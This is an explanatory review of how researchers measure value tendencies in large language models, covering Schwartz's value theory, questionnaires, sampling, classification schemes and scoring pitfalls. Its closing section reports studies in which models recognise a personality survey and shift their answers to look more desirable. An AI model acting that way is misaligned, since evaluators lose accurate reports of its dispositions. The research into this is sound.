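# How researchers measure human-like values in large language models: a classification of the methods

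## What psychologists mean by a value, and what can be observed in a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and people ask them questions in which values conflict, such as whether to report a colleague, how much to give up for an ageing parent, or who should get a scarce treatment first. The answers can consistently lean one way. Researchers try to measure this tendency to compare models with one another and with people, and to see how training has changed the models. Most of their concepts and many of their tests come from psychology, where Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon published one of the first values questionnaires in 1931.

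### Values and their neighbours

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that researchers now use most, for both people and language models. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) listed six features of values on which most theorists agree. A value is a belief tied to feeling, and it concerns a desirable goal. It holds across situations, so someone who values honesty cares about it at work, in sport and at home. It serves as a standard for judging actions, people and events. Each person's values form an order of importance, and this order guides what the person does more than any single value does.

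The last two features matter most for measurement, because nearly every act serves some values and works against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but mean giving up some pleasure, independence and excitement. Most people will agree that honesty and pleasure are both good, but they differ in which one they give up when the two conflict.

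An attitude is a like or dislike of a particular thing, such as a tax or a political party, whereas a value is abstract and applies to many things. A preference ranks one option above another, and is often all a researcher can observe. Values don't always imply such a ranking. Steinert (2023) notes in *Psychology and Value* that Schwartz's account rests on what people find desirable, and so allows two values to matter equally to the same person.

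Inferring a value from a preference is risky because different values can lead to the same preference. One well-known survey asks people to choose the most important goals for their country, and researchers usually interpret choosing "protecting freedom of speech" as a sign of tolerance. Schwartz points out that an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government could make the same choice.

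Moral judgement overlaps with values but does not cover all of them. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to language models, defines morality as sorting intentions, decisions and actions into right and wrong. Values include principles of that kind, but also priorities such as personal achievement, according to the encyclopaedia-style entry *Values* (2015). A person can value achievement without thinking it morally wrong for others not to.

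Personality traits describe what people are like, while values concern what they find important. Steinert distinguishes them by noting that people cite their values to justify what they did, whereas a trait can at most explain it. For example, "I value fairness" can justify a decision, but "I am an anxious person" does little to justify one. The meta-analysis *Personality traits and personal values* pooled 60 studies and found consistent but generally not large links between the two, which supports treating them as separate.

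### Schwartz's ten values and the value circle

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. The table lists the values with the goals he assigns to them in *Basic Human Values*. The values fall into four higher-order groups.

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
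| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Shared by openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
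| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

The ten values also form a circle. The table lists them in order around it, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values are based on similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, achievement is next to power because personal success tends to bring status, which helps with further success. It conflicts with benevolence because pursuing one's own success tends to get in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022) stresses that people can and do pursue opposed values, but not in a single act.

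This structure gives a testable prediction. If a behaviour or characteristic correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the other values should fall step by step in both directions round the circle. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) Schwartz reports a test with 3,210 South Africans who also completed a scale of how much they seek change. Scores on this scale correlated most strongly with stimulation, at 0.37. In one direction round the circle, the correlation fell to 0.26 for hedonism, 0.17 for achievement, 0.06 for power and −0.31 for security. In the other direction, it fell to 0.17 for self-direction and −0.18 for universalism, then levelled off at about −0.25.

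Samples from 67 countries show the same basic layout, but it is approximate and can be less clear in a single sample. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio, 2018) mapped the answers of British psychology students and found the broad layout again, but the statistical fit was poor and the conformity values fell among security and benevolence. The number of values can also vary. Schwartz's refined theory of 2012 has 19, most of them made by splitting the original ten, and Hanel and colleagues compare the circle to the colour spectrum, which can be divided into few bands or many. All of this evidence comes from people, so whether the circle appears in language models has to be tested separately.

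### Measuring values in people

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people about them. In the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 values, such as social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. In the later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), they read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. An obvious worry is that people may profess values they don't hold. *Personal values in human life* (Sagiv, Roccas and colleagues, 2017) describes values as reflecting what people think and state about themselves. Schwartz replies that, in studies from Finland and Israel, people who tried hardest to look good did not rate values as more important, and that the ratings are consistent with behaviour.

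Choice of university subject is one such behaviour. Among Israeli students, 47 who had chosen economics or business rated power at 3.54 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 2.66 for 36 humanities students. The economics and business students also rated achievement higher. Schwartz had expected the humanities students to rate universalism higher, and they did, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Observing behaviour avoids the problem of people paying lip service to values, but the same behaviour can have different motives. A student may pick economics for the salary, for the prestige or to please a parent.

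Allocation tasks narrow things down by fixing the options in advance. In the best-known modern version, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced, a participant divides money between themselves and a stranger. One item lets the participant keep any amount *x* from 50 to 100, and the stranger receives 150 − *x*. Six main items of this sort produce a single score, an angle:

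angle = arctan [(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept for self − 50)]

A larger angle means the person gives more weight to the other person's payoff. Someone who always gives the stranger as much as possible scores about 61 degrees, someone who always picks the most equal split scores about 37, and someone who always tries to finish as far ahead as possible scores about −16. To give the choices real consequences, the researchers selected participants by lottery and paid out one of their decisions in cash.

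People who say they care about others tend to give slightly more away. Heilman and Kusev (2020), in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, gave 63 adults both the PVQ and the allocation task, with hypothetical money, and found a correlation of 0.26 between self-transcendence and generosity. In the student sample of Hanel and colleagues, who used an older allocation task, none of the 19 values correlated with generous choices above 0.24. The correlations are low partly because dividing money with a stranger involves only one trade-off and leaves out values such as security and tradition. These figures are still a useful benchmark, because they show that a disagreement between two methods does not by itself set a language model apart from people.

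Psychologists judge any such test by two standards. The first is reliability, which means that a respondent who takes the test again should get about the same score. The allocation task does well on this standard. When Murphy and colleagues repeated it after one week, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.92. *Social value orientation modulates fairness processing during social decision-making*, a study of brain responses to unfair offers, found a correlation of 0.89 after a year.

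Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute, or construct, that it is meant to measure. One way to check it is to measure the same construct with two different instruments. Israeli students completed both of Schwartz's questionnaires, and the two scores for each value correlated at between 0.44 (conformity) and 0.70 (stimulation). Across the two questionnaires, each value correlated more strongly with itself than with any other value. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a respondent who always ticks the leftmost box gives the same answers every time, but those answers don't reflect the respondent's values.

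### What a language model gives a researcher to observe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It can pick the most probable token every time, called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

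A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, those probabilities stay the same at temperature 1. They become about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2. A researcher who counts answers will therefore record a strong lean toward A at 0.5 and a mild one at 2, even though the model is the same.

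A single answer is therefore a poor guide. Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models on primary care*, gave the same values questionnaire to each of four chatbots 20 times and averaged the results. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but it also makes retesting uninformative, because the same prompt should then produce the same answer every time. Rewording the question and checking whether the answer stays the same is a more informative test of reliability.

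Take a prompt that asks whether a doctor should tell a dying patient the truth when the family wants silence. It can give a researcher several kinds of evidence:

- **Sampled text.** The model writes a free answer, and the researcher examines which considerations it raises and how it weighs them.
- **Token probabilities.** If the prompt asks for A or B, the researcher can read off the probability of each letter without drawing a sample. Not every company discloses these figures.
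- **Choices.** The researcher records only which option the model picks, usually over many such pairs.
- **Conversation logs.** Here the researcher writes no prompt and instead studies records of what real users asked and what the model replied. Companies hold most of these records.
- **Activations.** While the network processes the prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for each token. Such a list is an activation, and researchers can test whether some pattern in it goes with, say, honesty. This requires access to the inside of the model, which outsiders normally have only when the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training has set.

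The version of the model a researcher tests also matters. Developers first train a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions, so it may well follow a survey question with another survey question. Further training on examples and human feedback turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests. Most public chatbots are instruction-tuned, and most studies of values test them.

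The extra training changes the results. According to Ye and colleagues, early models such as GPT-3 often scored high on tests of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, which they attribute to unfiltered training text, while later models score as agreeable and emotionally stable. A chatbot's results therefore partly reflect what its developer trained it to do. Instructing a model in the prompt to answer as a particular character can also change the values it displays.

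For these reasons, careful authors use the word "value" in a restricted sense when they write about models. Ye and colleagues use psychological terms for a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern in a model's responses, without claiming that a real psychological state underlies it. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues write of "value-like constructs", and interpret a high score on universalism as a tendency in the model's outputs, not as a personal preference. A broader term, "value tendency", means a systematic lean towards some values over others in a model's outputs or internal states, and it too implies nothing about experience.

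This usage leaves out the first of Schwartz's six features, that values are tied to feeling. Researchers can still test the other five by observing the model's behavior. The third, that a value holds across situations, is the most in doubt. Ye and colleagues report that the values a model shows on a questionnaire frequently differ from those it shows in open-ended conversation. Researchers still disagree about whether psychological tests detect a stable pattern in the model or only its skill at imitating what people write.

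## How the methods are classified

Several groups have published classifications that help distinguish results obtained by different methods. For example, two researchers may both report that a model favours benevolence, but one averaged ratings on a questionnaire, while the other counted how often benevolence appeared in what the model wrote to thousands of users.

### Published classifications

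Ye and colleagues sort psychological tests of language models by what they measure, how they measure it and how well. They divide the methods of measurement mainly into structured and unstructured tests. A structured test fixes both the question and the permitted answers, as a rating scale does. In an unstructured test, the model writes freely in a conversation, or plays a role and makes decisions in a simulated situation. Structured tests are quick to run and easy to score, but their results may not carry over to ordinary use. Unstructured tests are closer to ordinary use, but researchers have to determine what each text expresses by counting keywords, asking human raters or using another model as a judge.

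This division helps a researcher choose a test. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) divides tests more finely, by question format: multiple choice, yes-or-no judgement, ranking, rating or open-ended question. The format largely determines which statistics researchers can use. For example, they can correlate a model's ratings directly with human ratings, but they have to score free-text answers before they can calculate anything.

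*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by the stages of an evaluation: input, model, output and evaluation. The input may include a persona or a reworded question. At the model stage, researchers decide whether to show the model examples first or to train it further. They then take the output from either the token probabilities or the written text, and score it or compare it with human answers. This scheme is most useful when two studies of the same model disagree, because a reader can check each stage for differences in procedure.

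A third division, taken from economics, is between stated preferences, meaning what people say they prefer, and revealed preferences, meaning what their choices imply. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model gives when asked a general question with its decisions in detailed scenarios. The analogy is imperfect because a shopper who picks the more expensive coffee pays for it, while a model that picks an option in a written dilemma gives up nothing. *Value Compass Benchmarks*, a testing platform, similarly distinguishes knowing about values from acting on them. A model may correctly identify the benevolent option in a test and still not favour it when advising a user.

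None of these schemes separates claims about one answer from claims about a whole model. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition*, come closer by sorting research into three scales: the mechanisms inside the network, the model's responses to prompts, and its interactions as an agent. They also separate what researchers have to assume for each kind of research from what they often add without evidence. For a psychological experiment, researchers only have to assume that the model responds to stimuli and has internal representations that experiments can probe. The assumption they add without evidence is that the model has a human-like mind with consistent traits, emotions or identity. Li and colleagues argue that questionnaires depend on this added assumption, because psychologists designed them for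 a mental structure that the model would have to share. The criticism is weaker against researchers who use a score only to summarise outputs, but it does apply once they interpret the score as they would a person's.

The closest published match to a classification by scale and form is a Chinese-language work by 吕, 李 and colleagues (2025). *听其言，观其行* (roughly, "Listen to their words, watch their deeds") distinguishes four approaches to the "value tendencies" of large models by their scale of analysis and logic of representation. The scale limits what a conclusion can be about, and the form of representation limits what a researcher can calculate from it. The classification below uses these two dimensions, but draws the categories within them from the other works.

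### The scale of analysis

Every study has a unit that researchers observe and a unit that their conclusion is about. The two often differ, because researchers can observe a model only through particular answers or activations.

The smallest unit is an activation, and a claim at this scale is about how the network processes a particular piece of text.

A single answer comes next, and it may not be typical of the model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 match emojis to tweets, five times for each tweet, at a temperature of 0.2, a low setting meant to limit randomness. The five answers were not all the same on more than half of the tested queries. Picking an emoji is hardly a moral decision, but the result shows how much answers to a subjective task can vary even at a low temperature.

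A session is one whole conversation, in which everything already written influences what the model writes next. A persona prompt has a similar effect, so a result obtained under one applies to that persona. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity a language model's mental states would belong to, if it had any. They doubt that it would be the model as a whole, partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts. They also doubt that it would be the hardware, since several data centres may share the work of one conversation while a single chip handles many conversations at once. They consider the model as it runs in one conversation a stronger candidate, along with two candidates based on personas. Researchers can measure value tendencies without answering this question, but some services switch models during a conversation, so the responses in a single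 session may come from more than one model.

Most published claims are about a model's responses averaged over many contexts. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, spread over 625 scenarios, and treated each model as a population of responses. The meaning of such an average depends on what the researchers varied. Ye and colleagues distinguish three designs. Researchers can test the model in its default state, as if it were one individual. They can give it many personas, which measures how far prompts can shift its answers. Or they can keep the default state and reword the questions, which shows how stable the answers are.

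An average can also reflect a habit of answering. *Machine individuality* (2026) reports a study in which models rated a large set of words several times each. The researchers split every rating into four parts:

rating = consensus about the word + the model's general offset + the model's own deviation on that word + residual

A model that rates everything high has a large offset, which may be unrelated to its view of any particular word. Deviations specific to a model and a word accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average. Offsets also affect value scores, so a model with a high score for benevolence may simply score high on everything. Subtracting the achievement score from the benevolence score removes an offset that affects both equally.

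A still larger unit is a population of conversations, meaning the exchanges between a model and its real users over some period. These reflect what people ask for as well as how the model responds, so the values expressed in the conversations can change if a company sells the same model first to hospitals and then to banks.

The largest-scale methods compare models with human populations, such as the respondents to a national survey. A model can match a population's average answers without matching how people's answers relate to one another. Suppose half of the people in a country answer yes to two questions and the other half answer no to both. A model that answers yes to one question, chosen at random each time, and no to the other will match the country's average on each question but never give the same pair of answers as any person. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating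 LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that high average agreement with human data does not guarantee that a model's answers relate to one another as people's do. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describes a comparison that treats each run of a model as one participant and checks whether the ten Schwartz values relate to one another as they do among people.

### The form of representation

The simplest form is a score. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) defines value measurement as a function:

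f: (V, D) → **w**, where **w** is a list of *n* numbers

Here V is a system of values, such as Schwartz's ten, D is the data about the respondent, and **w** contains one number for each value. D can be questionnaire answers or ordinary text, so quite different methods can produce results in the same form. However, two lists of ten numbers may not measure the same thing.

A distribution preserves information that an average discards. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) represents a value as the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers to a question. Two models that choose "important" with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same most likely answer but different distributions. Estimating a distribution from written answers takes many samples. Shen and colleagues give the example of an option with a probability of 10%. If the only alternative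 has a probability of 90%, sampling at temperature 0.7 lowers the option's chance to about 4% per draw, so five draws will miss it 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead use "distribution" to describe how a model's whole ten-value profile varies over thousands of queries.

A ranking records order but not the size of the gaps, so scores of 5.2 and 5.1 produce the same ranking as scores of 5.2 and 2.0. A utility assigns each outcome a number that predicts choices, and it preserves the size of the gaps. Both usually come from forced choices, which produce a winner even when the model has no real preference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values, and the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Some of the order in a forced ranking may therefore come from the test itself.

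Researchers can label each text with the values it expresses and then count the labels. This method suits large collections of conversations, but a plain label does not show how strongly the text expresses a value or what the model would have given up for it.

The last form is a direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the numbers in an activation. If **a** is an activation and **v** is the direction a researcher has associated with benevolence, the position of **a** along **v** is:

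position = (**a** · **v**) / |**v**|

A larger number means that the activation lies further in the direction of **v**. The formula does not show whether **v** stands for benevolence or only for something that often accompanies it, such as a warm tone.

### The methods side by side

Each method also assumes something about what a value is. Philosophers have had a similar debate about desires, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders the main accounts by how much internal structure an agent must have. For dispositionalists, to want something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think or feel, in certain ways across many circumstances. Interpretationists attribute a desire to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well enough. Representationalists also require an internal state with the right content and the right role in processing. Most methods for measuring values in models require only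 a disposition to produce certain outputs. Utilities fit the interpretationist account, and methods that use activations look for the kind of internal state that representationalists require.

| Method | What researchers observe | What the claim is about | Form | What a value is, on this method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values questionnaire | Ratings of fixed items | The model under that prompt, or its average over runs | Score | An importance that the model reports |
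| Comparison with human surveys | Answers to questions that people have also answered | The model's place relative to a human group | Distribution or score | A position in a space that people and models share |
| Choice between named values | Picks between two abstract values | The model's stated preferences | Ranking | A priority that holds without a specific situation |
| Choice between outcomes | Picks between concrete options | The model across the cases tested | Ranking or utility | The ordering that best predicts choices |
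| Scored free text | Answers to open questions | One answer, or the model's average over prompts | Score | A lean that a judge can find in the text |
| Counts from real conversations | Replies to actual users | That population of conversations | Label | A consideration the model expresses when a situation calls for it |
| Reading of activations | Numbers inside the network | Its processing of the texts tested | Direction | An internal property that affects outputs |

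The claim "this model puts benevolence above achievement" can be tested on one hypothetical model with all seven methods. On a questionnaire, the model might answer that it closely resembles a person who cares for friends (an average rating of 5.4 out of 6) and only slightly resembles one who wants to impress others (3.6). The claim then means that the model reports benevolence as more important.

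Comparing the model's scores with a human survey makes the claim relative. If people in some country average 5.4 for benevolence and 3.0 for achievement, the model still scores higher on benevolence than on achievement, but by a smaller margin than they do. A researcher could fairly describe the model as more achievement-oriented than people in that country.

When asked which of the two values matters more in general, the model picks benevolence in nine out of ten wordings of the question. This is a stated preference. A choice between outcomes also specifies what is at stake. For example, an employee can either finish a report that would earn a promotion or drive a sick friend to hospital. The model may choose helping the friend in this case, but choose the report if the friend only has a cold. The claim that it prefers benevolence then holds only for a certain range of trade-offs, and a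 utility function can describe that range better than a ranking can.

In an example of the free-text method, a researcher asks a model whether to take a job abroad, and the model writes three paragraphs about ageing parents and one about career prospects. A judge scores the answer higher on benevolence. This score supports a claim only about what the answer emphasises, because the model might still end by recommending the job.

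The order could be reversed in logs of real conversations. If many users want help with job applications, achievement might appear in 15% of conversations and benevolence in 12%. This would not contradict the questionnaire, because the count depends on what users ask the model about.

It is hard to say what ranking one value above another would mean inside the network. The researcher may find that the hospital dilemma produces an activation far along the benevolence direction and less far along the achievement direction. But the two directions have no common unit, and a network can represent both values strongly before its output favours one. To support the claim that the model ranks benevolence above achievement, the researcher would have to change the activation along each direction and see how the model's choice changes.

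### Moving a claim from one scale to another

The most common mistake is to use an average over many contexts to predict what a model will do in a single conversation. Suppose two models each favour benevolence over achievement in 80% of their answers to 100 different scenarios. Model A has an 80% chance of favouring benevolence in every scenario. Model B always favours it in 80 scenarios and never in the other 20, all of which concern work. A user who asks Model B for career advice will therefore get an answer that favours achievement every time, despite the 80% average. Statisticians call this inference from a group to its members the ecological fallacy. Reporting results for each scenario alongside the average would show the difference between the two models.

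The opposite mistake is to draw general conclusions about a model from one striking conversation. Repeating the prompt would show whether the answer was due to chance, but not whether the model would respond similarly to other users with different problems.

Personas create a subtler version of the problem. In a human survey, the opinion of women as a group must equal the weighted average of the opinions of all the subgroups of women:

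P(yes | woman) = Σ P(subgroup | woman) × P(yes | woman in that subgroup)

*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) tests whether language models show this kind of consistency. The researchers asked models about abortion and immigration, first under personas that specified only sex, then under personas that added race, education and religion. They then grouped the detailed personas' answers by sex. How closely the answers matched women's opinion on abortion depended on how detailed the original personas were. A model's answers as "a woman" therefore don't summarize its answers as particular women, and researchers who want to describe a group have to test the model at the level of that group.

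Attempts to validate tests face a similar difficulty. Schwartz's value circle describes how values vary between people. One model's profile of ten scores contains no such variation, so researchers looking for the circle have to create variation by testing many models or by running one model many times under different prompts. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that nobody has established which of these differences correspond to differences between individuals. Finding the circle across 500 personas of one model may show that the model has learned how human values go together, but it does not show that the model's default answers come from a similar structure.

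Researchers can also wrongly infer a model's mechanisms from its outputs. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, results on a finite set of tests do not establish what produced the behaviour. A model could choose the sick friend because its network represents the friend's welfare, or because its training text contained many similar stories with that ending. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recommends two steps to distinguish such explanations. Probing tests whether an internal state carries the relevant information in a form the network could use. Intervention, altering the state and observing the output, tests whether the network does use it.

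## Giving a model a values questionnaire

To give a language model a values questionnaire, a researcher prompts it with questions written for people, collects its ratings and calculates a score for each value. Each step involves a choice that can change the result, even though the procedure is inexpensive and looks simple.

### Choosing a questionnaire

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the four questionnaires Schwartz developed. The table reports reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to the items for one value agree with one another (1 is the maximum). The last column gives the share of human samples in which all ten values were distinguishable.

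| Questionnaire | Items | What respondents rate | Average reliability | Samples with ten distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | Abstract terms, such as "equality" | 0.61 | 30% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | Descriptions of a person | 0.57 | 79% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | Descriptions of a person | 0.64 | 44% |
| PVQ-RR (revised) | 57 | One-sentence descriptions of a person | 0.77 | 80% |

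The PVQ-21 owes part of its 79% to larger samples from richer countries, where the values tend to separate more clearly.

The Schwartz Value Survey assumes that people have put their values into words and can report them directly, while the PVQ assumes only that they can recognise their values in a description of someone else. A typical PVQ item for conformity is "It is important to her never to annoy anyone".

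### From a prompt to a rating

The PVQ asks respondents to "think about how much each person is or is not like you" and choose one of six answers, from "not at all like me" (1) to "very much like me" (6), as worded in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Some chatbots respond to such questions by pointing out that an AI has no personal values, so researchers often reword the instruction. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues (2024) told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement reflected that style. The chatbots gave ratings, but these described the style their creators intended. A model may describe its developer's intentions correctly and still behave differently.

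The answer scale has two points for dissimilarity and four for similarity because people use the positive side more. A model that answered at random would therefore average 3.5, between "a little like me" and "somewhat like me", and would seem to hold every value mildly.

Researchers also have to decide whether to present the items one at a time or all together. If all 57 items are in one prompt, each can influence the answers to the others. Shuffling the items on every run spreads this influence more evenly.

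The order of the answer options also affects the model's answers. Six options can appear in 720 orders, which is too many to test for every item. Researchers usually rotate the list one place at a time until each option has appeared once in each position, which takes six prompts per item.

The researcher can then sample answers or read the probability of each option. Suppose a model gives "like me" (5) a probability of 0.55 and "somewhat like me" (4) a probability of 0.45. At temperature zero it should always answer 5, but its expected rating is 4.55. In practice, a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model at that setting produced 80 different texts.

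When a model refuses to answer, researchers can leave out the item, press for an answer or count the refusal as neutral. Shen and colleagues divide each unusable answer equally among the options. On a six-point scale, a model that answers 6 half of the time and refuses the other half would score 4.75 under this rule, but 6 if they left out the refusals.

### Averaging the ratings and subtracting the mean

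The researcher averages the ratings of the items for each value, then subtracts the respondent's average rating of all the items:

centred score = mean rating for the value − mean rating of all items

*AI and My Values* (2026), a study of how people judge a chatbot's reading of their values, centres its human participants' PVQ-RR scores by subtracting each person's average rating over the whole questionnaire. The same method works for a model. Suppose its ratings average 5.5 for benevolence, 4.0 for achievement and 4.5 over the whole questionnaire. Its centred scores are then +1.0 for benevolence and −0.5 for achievement.

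The subtraction removes a respondent's general tendency to rate items high or low, such as a habit of agreeing with almost everything. It also fits Schwartz's view that the relative importance of values guides behaviour.

Centred scores do not measure absolute importance. A second model with averages of 3.5, 2.0 and 2.5 would get the same +1.0 and −0.5, although it rated most of the descriptions as unlike itself. A negative score also does not necessarily mean that a model rejected a value. The first model got −0.5 for achievement but rated it at 4.0, or "somewhat like me".

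A value's centred score can also change when the model's rating of that value does not. If a new version of the first model still rates benevolence at 5.5 but rates security and tradition higher, its overall mean might rise to 5.0. Its centred benevolence score would then fall from +1.0 to +0.5. Someone comparing the two versions could wrongly conclude that the new one had rated benevolence lower.

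In people, the mean that centring removes can carry information. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, analysed a survey of 54,673 people in 29 European countries. People with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to say they had a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22). Centring also cut the correlation between self-direction and this sense of direction from 0.23 to 0.11. Borg and Bardi suggest that the mean partly reflects how far values as a whole guide a person, and they leave open whether researchers should centre. Schwartz's scoring manual, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), recommends centring for some analyses and not for others. It is unclear what a high mean indicates in a language model, so it makes sense to publish the raw averages alongside the centred scores.

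### What the method assumes

A questionnaire score describes more than a set of answers only if some stable property, or latent trait, causes the answers. Psychologists often write this as an item response model. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, apply one to language models, which for a single trait is:

P(rating of *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*aθ* − *κ*))

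Here *θ* is the strength of the trait, *a* is how strongly the item depends on it, and *κ* is the threshold for a rating of *k*. Each item has its own *a* and thresholds, and only *θ* varies between respondents. Reordering the options or swapping a word for a synonym should therefore barely change the answers.

The method also assumes that the model can report on the trait accurately. A model could consistently favour security in financial advice and still rate security low on a questionnaire. It could also give consistent ratings because it has learned how a helpful assistant is supposed to answer. High reliability would not rule out either problem.

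### The typical profile

In the most recent broad study, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), Huang, Qin and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to ten models available in 2025, including Claude-4-Sonnet, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Five of the models came from American companies and five from Chinese ones. The researchers used five versions of the prompt, ran each ten times with the items shuffled, and centred the scores. The models consistently ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. The profiles of any two models correlated above 0.85, except for Gemini's, which had an average correlation of 0.70 with the others.

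Earlier studies agree on only part of this. In their review, Ye and colleagues also report high universalism and benevolence and low power and achievement, but list conformity and security among the favoured values. In the 2023 study by Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all scored above the human median on universalism and below it on power and achievement. Three of the four also scored below the median on security, and the models differed on benevolence and conformity.

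Some of the disagreement may arise because the studies used different baselines. Huang and colleagues described a value as low when it fell below the model's own average, whereas Hadar-Shoval and colleagues compared the chatbots with the median of 49 cultural groups. A model can therefore rate security above its own average but below the human median.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues concluded that the PVQ-RR was reliable and valid for chatbots, but their evidence was limited. Alpha ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, but they calculated it from 40 runs pooled across four chatbots, and differences between chatbots can raise alpha even if each one answers inconsistently. They also gave each chatbot two dilemmas ten times, and all 80 answers matched the chatbots' profiles. But they had picked values on which the chatbots differed strongly from people, so the dilemmas did not test whether smaller differences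 in score predict anything.

### Option order and prompt wording

Models often choose an answer because of its label or position. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which LLaMA-30B answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, balanced so that no letter should have been favoured. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured C. The label seemed to matter more than the position, although other researchers have found that models favour the last option.

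On a values questionnaire where A means "not at all like me", a preference for the letter A could lower every rating. Centring removes this distortion if it affects all items equally. But this preference will probably change more answers where the model gives the options similar probabilities, so it may lower the scores for some values more than others.

Rewording the prompt also changes the scores. Huang and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which averaged 9.3% for the PVQ-40 across their five versions of the prompt, compared with 2.5% when the same models chose between actions in everyday scenarios. For a raw score of 4.5, 9.3% would be about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the −0.5 for achievement in the example above. A questionnaire result from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of a small difference between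 two values.

### Socially desirable answers

Language models, like people, sometimes answer questionnaires in a way that makes them look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested this in 2023 with a 100-item personality questionnaire. When they raised the number of questions per prompt from one to 20, GPT-4's average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across five traits, the average shift was 1.20 times the standard deviation among people, which is very large.

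Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the model recognising a test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect on its answers as asking five questions at once. Paraphrasing and shuffling the questions made little difference. Writing every item in the negative cut the shift by about half, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain all of it.

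If values questionnaires have the same problem, a model that sees all 57 items at once may get a different profile from one that sees them one at a time. Centring the scores would not help, because social desirability raises some values and lowers others. That bias would also produce roughly the profile researchers usually find, with high benevolence and low power. However, developers train chatbots to be helpful, so the same profile could reflect how the models actually respond to users. Questionnaire scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

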